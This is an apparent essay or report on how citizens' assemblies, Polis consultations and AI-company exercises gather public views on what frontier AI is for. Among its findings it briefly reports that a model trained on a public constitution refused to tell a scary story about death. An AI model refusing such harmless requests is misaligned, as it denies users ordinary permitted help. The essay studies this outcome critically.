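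South Korea is giving experts a larger part in the drafting. It planned for 20 of the 200 citizens to join 20 experts in October, after the full group had met, and turn the results into policy proposals. This should make the proposals more practical, but experts hold half the seats, and the other 180 citizens don't get to check whether the text still reflects what they meant.

AI can help with drafting, too. The Belgian organisers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, summarise some of the discussions, and its summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. The main problem was poor sound from laptop microphones. But a panel on the future of AI companies would be wiser to use a model that none of those companies made, or to have people take the notes. The Swiss members deliberated without AI and were proud of having done so.

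### Voting

The Belgian members voted on each message separately, after hearing from anyone who wanted to explain their reasons. They approved all nine, with only a few abstentions and votes against. The report includes the objections. For example, one member thought that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and that nobody could say whether the polluter was the developer or the user. The Swiss members voted to choose among competing drafts, but their report doesn't give the results, so readers can't tell how close the votes were.

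The difference matters a great deal in a small group. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen members votes for something, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 60% of a 40-member assembly votes for a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Had the whole population gone through the same process, support could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% to 75%, so a majority might have been against. With 100 members and the same 60% vote, the margin falls to just under 10 points, which puts the lower end at about 50%. If 36 of 40 members agree, support in the population would very likely be above three quarters. These margins assume a purely random draw, so they don't include the bias from people who declined to take part.

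If recommendations need a high level of support, members may drop every controversial idea and recommend more education, which hardly anyone opposes. A convenor could therefore require 80% for a recommendation, but publish the vote and the minority's reasons whenever support falls short. On a question like whether to build superintelligence, a published split of 24 to 16 would be more informative than a bland sentence that all 40 members could accept.

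### Publication

The EPFL AI Center published the Swiss proposals in February 2026 in the exact words the members approved. Only the French text is official. The report gives a total of 20 proposals, but its English version lists 19.

People may not read what an assembly publishes. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and the members wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the media took. Such limited coverage weakens the exercise, because the rest of the public can't learn from a discussion they never hear about. A convenor could broadcast the expert sessions and have members present the results themselves, while keeping the small-group discussions private so that people feel free to change their minds.

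### Did they discuss what AI is for?

All four assemblies mostly discussed how people should use AI and how governments should regulate it. In Switzerland the proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI ethics, a label for work made by humans, help for people who lose their jobs, and more money for sport and the arts so that people keep meeting one another.

The Swiss members did state a purpose in their opening message, writing that AI must serve human beings and summing this up as "good servant, bad master". They asked for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves and wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. But none of the proposals addresses whether anyone should build more powerful systems, even though 63% of the people who answered the survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The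 report's list of topics for the opening lecture includes the history of AI and the computing power it needs, but not that danger.

The Belgian panel came closer to addressing the purposes of frontier AI development. Its first message was that AI should help people without replacing them, which conflicts with OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also objected that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, decide the direction of AI development. In response, it proposed building up several European companies and investing more, so it wanted more competitors rather than a different aim. The members admitted that they had not fully developed their view on economics and power, and proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

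They also asked for global agreements on ethics, climate and social justice in AI, and pointed to agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. They went further than the EU's AI Act on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), which they wanted treated as high-risk. Press Club Brussels concluded that the Act still did not fully match citizens' concerns, particularly over deepfakes and the environment.

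The British panel had the best opportunity to discuss frontier AI, since that was the summit's subject. But its members got most of their evidence from the AI Fringe, a separate series of events that deliberately went beyond the summit's focus on the safety of frontier AI. They recommended a global body for governing AI that would include citizens, a British system with citizens at the centre of decisions, training for workers and a continuing national conversation. These proposals are mainly about who should decide, and they leave the purpose of frontier AI development for later participants to settle.

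The Korean question is how to share the results of AI's growth, which it assumes will happen. According to *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정* (정, 2026), the government wants to protect people's basic rights and spread the benefits of AI growth evenly. The agenda covered income, jobs, public services and how to pay for them. The proposals were due in November and the final recommendations by the end of 2026.

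Sharing the benefits is a real public purpose, and a government can measure whether it has succeeded. But the convenor, the Committee for Basic Society, asked citizens what a basic society should look like, so it had already chosen the general shape of the answer. An interviewee in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’* says Korean citizens are struggling to participate meaningfully in systems that powerful industries and the state largely shape.

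### When experts disagree about extinction

An assembly on whether to build superintelligence would have to hear about the risk of human extinction, which experts disagree widely about. Giving one speaker to each side would mislead members, because there are more than two sides. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Many researchers gave much lower or much higher estimates. Others think the debate distracts from the harm AI does now.

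Choosing speakers in proportion to expert opinion also has problems. Machine learning experts know how models work, but they aren't necessarily good at forecasting, and many earn their living from AI. The results of any survey of expert opinion will also depend on who counts as an expert.

A better approach would be to let each camp nominate its own speakers and check the briefing material for errors. Before the assembly starts, the speakers could write a joint document setting out what they agree on, where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Members would watch the speakers question one another and could also ask each of them for a probability and the reasoning behind it, since words like "unlikely" can mean different things to different people.

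The members don't have to settle the scientific dispute over how dangerous superintelligence would be. They could recommend, for example, that nobody may build it until independent specialists who disagree today all put the risk below a certain level. Members on both sides can support that rule, because those who think the danger is tiny will expect the condition to be easy to meet and those who think it is large will expect it to be hard.

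### Relying on the companies for information

AI companies know the most about their own models, especially unreleased ones. The Belgian panel complained that knowledge was concentrated in a few companies, and wanted governments to have neutral, independent advisers with as much expertise as the industry.

An assembly needs to hear from the AI companies, because otherwise members would miss important facts and the companies could dismiss the results as uninformed. But company staff should appear only as witnesses, and someone else should write the introduction to the subject. Former employees, outside testers and academics could then comment on what the companies said. Embedded evaluators, like those now working at Anthropic, would be particularly useful if their contracts allowed them to testify.

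Some facts will have to stay secret, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon. A parliament could give a few independent specialists the power to inspect that material and tell the assembly's members what it implies. If a company refuses to answer a question, the assembly should publish the refusal and say how it affected the members' judgement, because otherwise companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

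### When the facts change before the end

Belgium's panel met for the first time on 24 February 2024. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March, before the panel's second weekend, and the member states gave it their final approval on 21 May. The panel's members wanted the Act to move deepfakes to a higher risk category, but they presented their results on 25 May, after the law was final.

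The organisers expected AI to change quickly, so they asked for a general vision instead of technical recommendations. A general vision is less likely to go out of date, but it is also easier to ignore. The situation can also change while an assembly is still meeting. An assembly that opened in early September 2026 and closed a month later would have begun before Amodei called for a slower pace and ended after six technology leaders had signed the Accord with Trump.

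Organisers can plan for new developments in AI during the assembly by fixing a date for the main briefing and holding a short update before the final vote. Members can also attach conditions to their recommendations, so that a new event triggers a response they have already agreed on. For instance, they might accept AI systems that do research under human supervision, but require a pause if the systems start to design their successors without supervision.

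Once a single assembly ends, its members are no longer there to consult about unexpected developments in AI. One solution is to bring the same people back after a year. A more ambitious one is to make the assembly permanent. Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay* reports that South Korea is setting up a permanent national system of deliberation by randomly selected citizens. A standing assembly on AI could respond within weeks, since it would already have staff, speakers and trained members. But members who stayed for years would gradually become insiders whom companies could lobby, so a new lottery should replace some of them every few months.

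## Consulting very large numbers of people

A citizens' assembly leaves almost everybody out. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* argues that a good random sample is likely to represent a population better than the voters in a low-turnout election. But it also discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if members change their minds a great deal while deliberating, many people outside the assembly will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them.

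A consultation that anyone can join avoids this problem, but reading a million answers at 30 seconds each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Somebody has to summarize the answers, and the method they choose affects what the public seems to want.

### How Polis works

Polis is free software for collecting and sorting the opinions of large groups. Its developers began work on it in 2012, and governments in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and elsewhere have used it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which has six steps:

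1. The convenor writes a prompt and usually a few opening statements, called seed statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's, so there are no threads to drag off topic.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It counts agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each gap with that statement's average and drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
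4. It turns the table into a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together.
5. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
6. It scores each statement by how widely all the groups agree with it.

The software never analyses what the statements mean. It uses only the votes, so it works in any language.

In 2015 almost 2,000 people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be legal there. They split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. A poll that asked only whether to allow Uber would not have shown this agreement. Polis can also handle far more people. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations, the largest of which had 33,547 participants. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, a guide from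 the nonprofit that maintains the software, says it can now support hundreds of thousands.

### Scoring agreement between groups

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis finds common ground. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Because of the added 1 and 2, a group that hasn't voted on a statement gets an estimate of one half, and a single vote can't push the estimate to 0 or 1. The software then multiplies the estimates for all the groups.

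Suppose 100 people form one group of 80 and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but statement B has more than twice its score because 70% of each group supports it. Statements score higher when they are acceptable to every group, and the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. This equal weighting is useful if the 20 are people whose jobs AI is about to replace and the other 80 want to go ahead without compensating them. It is less attractive if the 20 are investors in AI companies and statement A would make those companies pay for the harm they cause.

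The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it split the group of 80 into two groups of 40, with 28 people in each agreeing with statement B, the score would fall from 0.47 to 0.33 without anyone changing their mind. Gelauff found that a convenor can't reproduce the groups from the exported votes, because the software starts each new calculation from the previous one. The developers also chose the limit of two to five groups, so Polis would report between two and five even if a public had no real camps, or had eight.

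### What the score hides

The biggest weakness of this score for decisions about AI is how it treats the questions that divide people most. Those questions help to create the groups, because people who vote differently on them are placed apart on the map. The groups then disagree on them almost by construction, so statements about those questions get low scores.

If 60 of 100 people agree with the statement "Nobody should build superintelligence", 57 of them from a group of 60 and three from a group of 40, the statement scores 0.09. "AI should help people", supported by 58 people in the first group and 38 in the second, scores 0.88. A convenor who publishes only the highest-scoring statements will report that the public wants helpful AI and omit that a majority wants no superintelligence.

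A small British Polis conversation about AI in March 2026 shows how a majority view can rank near the bottom of a list. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* ranks the conversation's 20 statements by their overall support and their support in the least favourable group, a slightly different method from the official score. The top statement, which 94% supported, was that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them. A call to slow AI down until people know more about its effects ranked 16th, although 62% supported it and 24% opposed it. The conversation had only 62 participants, and one of its three groups had seven members, so these figures are weak evidence of British opinion.

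Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that vaguer statements did not attract broader support in data from two large public discussions. They measured vagueness by how much people would disagree about what a statement permits in particular cases, mostly using AI models to play the people. If anything, vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. A convenor therefore has little reason to make a proposal vaguer to gain support. A clear statement can be uncontroversial, like the one in the British conversation that people should be told when AI helps decide their benefits.

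Polis also counts a pass as a vote, so a participant who is unsure about a statement lowers its score as much as one who opposes it. Participants cannot mark a statement as important. They can agree both that AI should cure diseases as soon as possible and that everyone should slow down, without having to choose between the two. Gelauff found that participants see fewer than half of the statements.

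In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) makes the more basic objection that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". She argues that people form opinions in relation to one another, whereas Polis collects votes on isolated statements and labels the overlap consensus. Her example is a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no connection between the statements it had supposedly agreed on. Connor is right that this overlap isn't consensus, since participants who never exchange reasons haven't reached an agreement. But the overlap is still worth knowing about, as the Uber case showed. Most of her evidence comes from media coverage and the developers' public statements, so it doesn't show how participants in general feel about the results.

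In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which Gelauff cites, people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from another voting-based method than by the one from Polis. A convenor could reduce several of these problems by publishing each statement's overall support beside its score and reporting the most divisive statements as prominently as the popular ones.

### What AI companies have asked the public

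AI companies have run several large exercises of their own. None of the companies asked whether it should build more capable AI.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | How close it came to asking what AI is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | Not asked, but some people wrote about it anyway |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten research teams and their participants | Tested ways of asking the public about rules for AI | Outside the call for proposals |
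| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discussed how chatbots should treat users | Not asked |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked a chatbot's possible answers | Not asked |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude | Talked to an AI about their uses and hopes | Asked what they hoped to use AI for |

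### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in 2023 to write a constitution for an AI model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who, as a group, resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had attracted more spam.

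The instructions began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted a rule as irrelevant if the training method couldn't put it into effect, as with "The AI should report illegal activity".

They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. Each score was the product of the estimated probabilities of agreement in two groups, and such a product can't be larger than either probability, so every included statement had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That understates the protection for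 the smaller group, although up to 28% of each group could still be outvoted on any statement.

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and thought it unlikely that these had affected the result much. But at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final constitution, including five of those seven. They may be there because they were popular. Still, Small and colleagues warn that early statements in a Polis conversation get more votes than later ones, so the organisers can't rule out that the seed statements influenced the outcome.

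The organisers asked participants for rules of behaviour, but some wrote about the purpose of AI. One statement was "AI should be humanity's helpers and be an assistant to all human beings". The organisers had to turn every statement into an instruction for comparing two answers, so this view about AI's purpose became a rule that the chatbot should choose whichever answer "most acts as humanity's helpers" and assists everyone.

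The constitution doesn't settle the hardest question of value, which is whether the common good or the individual comes first. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither won enough support across the groups. The constitution also doesn't rank its 75 principles, so conflicts among them are left to the model.

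Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. During the training, an AI judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and the model learned to prefer answers like that one. The tests gave these results:

- **General knowledge and mathematics:** the models were practically equal. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model.
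- **Social bias:** the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which its constitution mentions and the standard one doesn't.
- **Conversation:** people who compared the models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

The models sometimes gave quite different answers to the same question. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the standard model replied that it had no view. But the public's model also refused to tell a scary story about death, probably because of a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". People who voted for a kind chatbot may not have wanted it to refuse requests for scary stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour before they vote, which could have prevented this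 refusal.

The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles from the public without a visible loss of ability. But the tests didn't measure how closely the model followed those principles. Huang and colleagues say they didn't address public input into a company's organisation or governance, and they warn against presenting their method as suitable for that.

Anthropic made modest use of the results. In March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. A small internal team had written it with advice from outside experts and from the model, but without public input, according to Landemore.

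### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. In its call for proposals, OpenAI asked what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law, and said the experiments would not bind its decisions for the time being. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach would allow.

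In February 2025 OpenAI said it wanted "much more broad public input" and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a larger result about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects. For each of five to 20 prompts, each participant ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. Participants didn't comment on the Model Spec itself, but OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to it.

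People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because a random ranking would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers. The model that applied the Model Spec had also learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people whatever the document contained.

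Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review decided which ones to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt changes that would have allowed politically tailored material and erotica. Its reason for caution about politically tailored material was sensible, since people who judge one answer at a time can't see the danger of mass persuasion. But OpenAI never took the final proposals back to the participants, and said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

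The consultation was therefore about details, and the company kept every decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. It also describes public input as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which covers the use of AI but not the decision to build it.

### Meta's Community Forums

In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying that takes place in virtual reality. Participants met online in small groups, in a format close to a deliberative poll, so they could hear one another's reasons. The exercise was much larger than any citizens' assembly described above.

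Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like people and remember past conversations, as long as users know. The forums also covered cultural differences and how long companies should keep data.

These forums show that thousands of people in many countries can deliberate online at about the same time, but their subject was narrow. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Meta had recently asked more than 2,000 people about chatbots, but not about that aim.

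### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries, in 70 languages. According to Landemore, the questions included how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

This exercise came closer than the others to asking what AI is for. People answered in their own words, so they could mention a purpose that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. But people asked about their own hopes are likely to mention things like finishing work earlier or learning Spanish, and millions of such hopes don't establish a public purpose. Some critics dismiss exercises like this as market research.

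Landemore regards the interviews as proof that the whole world can be consulted, and her plan for doing so begins with an AI-led consultation. The interviews do prove that a company can put the same questions to a huge number of people very quickly, but they can't show what the public thinks, because the people interviewed don't represent the public.

### Why users are not a sample of the public

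Claude's users chose to use it, so interviewing them misses people who distrust AI, can't afford a device or have never heard of Claude. It also misses most people who lost their jobs to AI without ever using a chatbot. Among users, only those with time and goodwill towards Anthropic are likely to complete an interview.

Interviewing more people doesn't correct the bias that comes from interviewing only a chatbot's users. Suppose half of a population wants AI development to slow down, and 20% of those people use the chatbot, compared with 40% of everyone else. Only a third of the users will want a slowdown. If the company that runs the chatbot interviews 81,000 users at random, the margin of error will be about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate will be about 17 points too low. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole population would usually come within about three points of the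 right answer.

In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a mail survey about the presidential election. It had taken many of the names from lists of telephone and car owners, and people who disliked President Roosevelt were more likely to reply. The magazine predicted that he would lose badly, but he won 61% of the vote. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with a far smaller sample.

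Landemore accepts that a consultation through chatbots would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. The comparison works for a list of principles that people can revise, but less well for a decision to build superintelligence, which people excluded from the consultation might never get the chance to reverse.

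A convenor can keep the benefits of an open consultation by putting the same questions to a random sample at the same time. The open consultation collects ideas from anyone, and the sample shows how many people share them. If the results differ, as they did over genetically modified crops in Britain, the convenor should take the percentages from the sample.

### AI as a mediator

Some researchers want AI to collect people's views and also help them reach agreement. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can produce public opinion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in October 2024, after experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

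The Habermas Machine starts by asking about five people to write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that wins a simulated election. The group members then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a new version.

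Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group.

The system had a small advantage over the human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. The members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check whether their claims were true. The lack of fact-checking may be acceptable in a discussion of the voting age, but it would be a serious gap in one about superintelligence, where five people could agree on something false.

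*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment on people who don't get their way. It involved 181 online workers and topics such as the minimum wage and hiring foreign workers. An AI interviewed some of them aloud for about 45 minutes about their lives and views. Some participants also explored a display of other people's positions, where they could click to hear the experiences behind them. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their own preferences.

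People who used the display trusted the process more, understood others better and thought the decisions more legitimate, but they did not consistently become more curious about the other side or more willing to talk to it. These gains are encouraging for any decision about AI that leaves a large minority unhappy. However, the display made people more accepting of decisions without giving them more power over the outcome, so a convenor could also use it to make an unfair process feel fair. The positions on the display were an AI's predictions from the interviews, not votes, although people could mark a prediction about themselves as wrong.

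### What gets lost in an AI summary

AI models can now sort more answers than any human team would have time to read. Their summaries can be fluent but wrong, and hardly anyone would notice. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that limits on how much text a model could take in at once noticeably reduced the quality of its results. Newer models can take in far more, so that problem has shrunk.

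Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that summarising tools smooth over disagreements, lose uncommon views and favour the way speakers of the majority language frame a subject. In his example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might file those 200 under "community impact" or leave them out. In a consultation on AI, a rare comment could be the most important one, for instance if it came from an engineer who had noticed a danger. Weinberg points out that no international standard exists for such tools, although there are norms for monitoring voting machines.

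The models also have their own leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. The models also covered a narrower range of values than people do. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that the gap between the opinions expressed by the models they tested and those of Americans was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

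These studies measured the opinions that models give when asked, and a model could still summarise other people's views fairly. But the danger is greatest when summarising requires judging what matters. If a million people say what they want from AI, some will talk about God, family duty or national pride. A model that treats those answers as unusual may rephrase them in terms of personal choice, and people reading the summary would not know it had done so.

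Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, which would leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models. Reporting the results by region would also help, because a single world average hides differences such as the greater emphasis on privacy in the West and on development in Africa and India.

Weinberg's remedy is to show participants how the system classified their answers and let them dispute the classification. People can also check a summary by reading a random sample of the answers, and one person can read 400 short answers in a few hours. If 2% of all the answers express some objection, like the 200 comments in 10,000, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 3,000. If the objection appears in the sample but not in the summary,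 the convenor knows that the model dropped it.

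## Organising a process for the whole world

About four fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build the most capable AI models. These people will use the models, compete with them for work and share the danger if something goes badly wrong. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Landemore. Even if that included every American, more than 500 million users lived outside the United States.

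A national process can't settle the purposes of frontier AI development alone. An assembly in Kenya could decide that nobody should build superintelligence, but American companies could ignore it. An American assembly would have more influence over those companies, but its members might accept a danger to the whole world in return for benefits that go mostly to Americans. If they voted to stop development instead, Chinese companies could carry on.

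### Five templates

In 2024 Connected by Data, the campaign group behind Britain's People's Panel on AI, worked with two other organisations, Iswe and Kiito, on an options paper about worldwide citizen deliberation. It describes five templates:

1. Citizens review what AI summits and international scientific reports have produced.
2. An independent global assembly, chosen by lottery, deliberates on AI.
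3. Local groups around the world hold a series of dialogues, and organisers combine the results.
4. Large numbers of people contribute online, with software to sort their views.
5. Organisers of deliberations on other subjects add a question about AI.

A global assembly would have the most room to discuss what AI is for. Citizens who review a summit start from the agenda governments chose, although they know who should answer them. Local dialogues could also ask about purpose, but the answers from hundreds of meetings would be hard to combine. An assembly on hospitals that added one question about AI would probably focus on AI in hospitals.

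Patel and Wilson (2025) also recommend four next steps in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* The first is "institutional docking", or attaching the process to an institution that will receive its results. The others are to invest in deliberation at scale, create ways for organisers to learn from one another, and connect with social movements. Docking is the hardest, because no world parliament exists to commission an assembly.

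### Landemore's three tiers

In an earlier plan, from *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), the United Nations would commission a global assembly, but separate groups would design, govern and run the process. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help to govern it, with a balance between rich and poor countries. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would then turn these into policies for their own countries.

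One precedent is the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022. It combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens each with national panels and a multilingual website that had 5 million visitors.

By August 2026 Landemore doubted that there was time to begin this way. Her newer plan has three tiers, and each can replace the one before it:

1. **Consultation by AI.** Companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a short interim draft within months.
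2. **Online deliberation.** Participants discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. **Assemblies.** Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results go to a global assembly, convened by the UN, which can ratify, amend or discard the earlier text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades although many signatories violate it.

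The order of the tiers is an advantage if AI develops faster than expected, because the world would have at least an imperfect statement of what people want, whereas a plan that began with assemblies might have produced nothing. But the companies would run the tier that is most likely to happen. Their draft would also shape the later discussions, since people who are given a text tend to edit it rather than start again.

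The first tier also has a large geographical gap. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, where about one person in six lives. Chinese companies could ask the same questions through their own models, but the state censors those models. Another 2.2 billion people don't use the internet at all, according to a 2025 estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Company consultations have shown that a chatbot can reach people in most countries, but the first tier would still miss billions of people, including nearly everyone in China, one of the two countries that matter most.

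### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

In September 2026, 11 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global assembly with a narrower task, the pace of frontier AI. They describe a race between companies within each country, inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules at home by arguing that China will win, so a truce between the two governments would also remove the companies' best excuse.

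Landemore and Tang think the race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others.

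In this version of the game, the stag is a shared slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, but they don't need a world government to force them to.

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this choice of game. Each cell gives one player's payoff:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
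| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will pace. In the stag hunt, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so a player should pace when *p* is above 3/4. A player who puts the chance at 60% will race, even though both would be better off pacing. If inspections raise that estimate to 90%, the same player will pace.

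Assurance is harder to achieve with more players, because the joint effort fails if even one of them defects. Suppose a company has six rivals, and each is 95% likely to keep to an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep to it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which is just below the threshold.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for every possible *p*. Even a player who is certain that the rival will pace does better by racing, so assurance alone achieves nothing. It may make things worse, because a player who knows that the rival has slowed down also knows that a lead is available.

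A penalty is one of two changes that could restore cooperation. If a country loses 2 points for racing while the other paces, its payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt again. Landemore suggests penalties for countries that refuse to take part in her larger plan, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips. The chip penalty would be hard to use against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

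The other change is to repeat the game. A player who cheats gains 1 point in that round, but if the rival notices and races from then on, the cheater loses 1 point in every later round. Players who expect more than one later round would therefore expect to end up worse off by cheating. Inspections help even in a prisoner's dilemma because they shorten the time before the rival notices. But this works only if the players expect later rounds, and a country that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage may not.

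### Which game are the US and China playing?

The American government talks as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Someone who believes this would rather win alone than slow down together. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer also sees the two countries heading for confrontation over AI.

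China's position is less clear. Its five-year plan puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on reaching AGI. This could mean that China would lose little from a shared slowdown, or that its leaders expect to catch up later. But either country can ruin the agreement alone. If the United States will race whatever happens, China gets 0 for pacing and 3 for racing, so it should race too, even if it would have preferred to cooperate.

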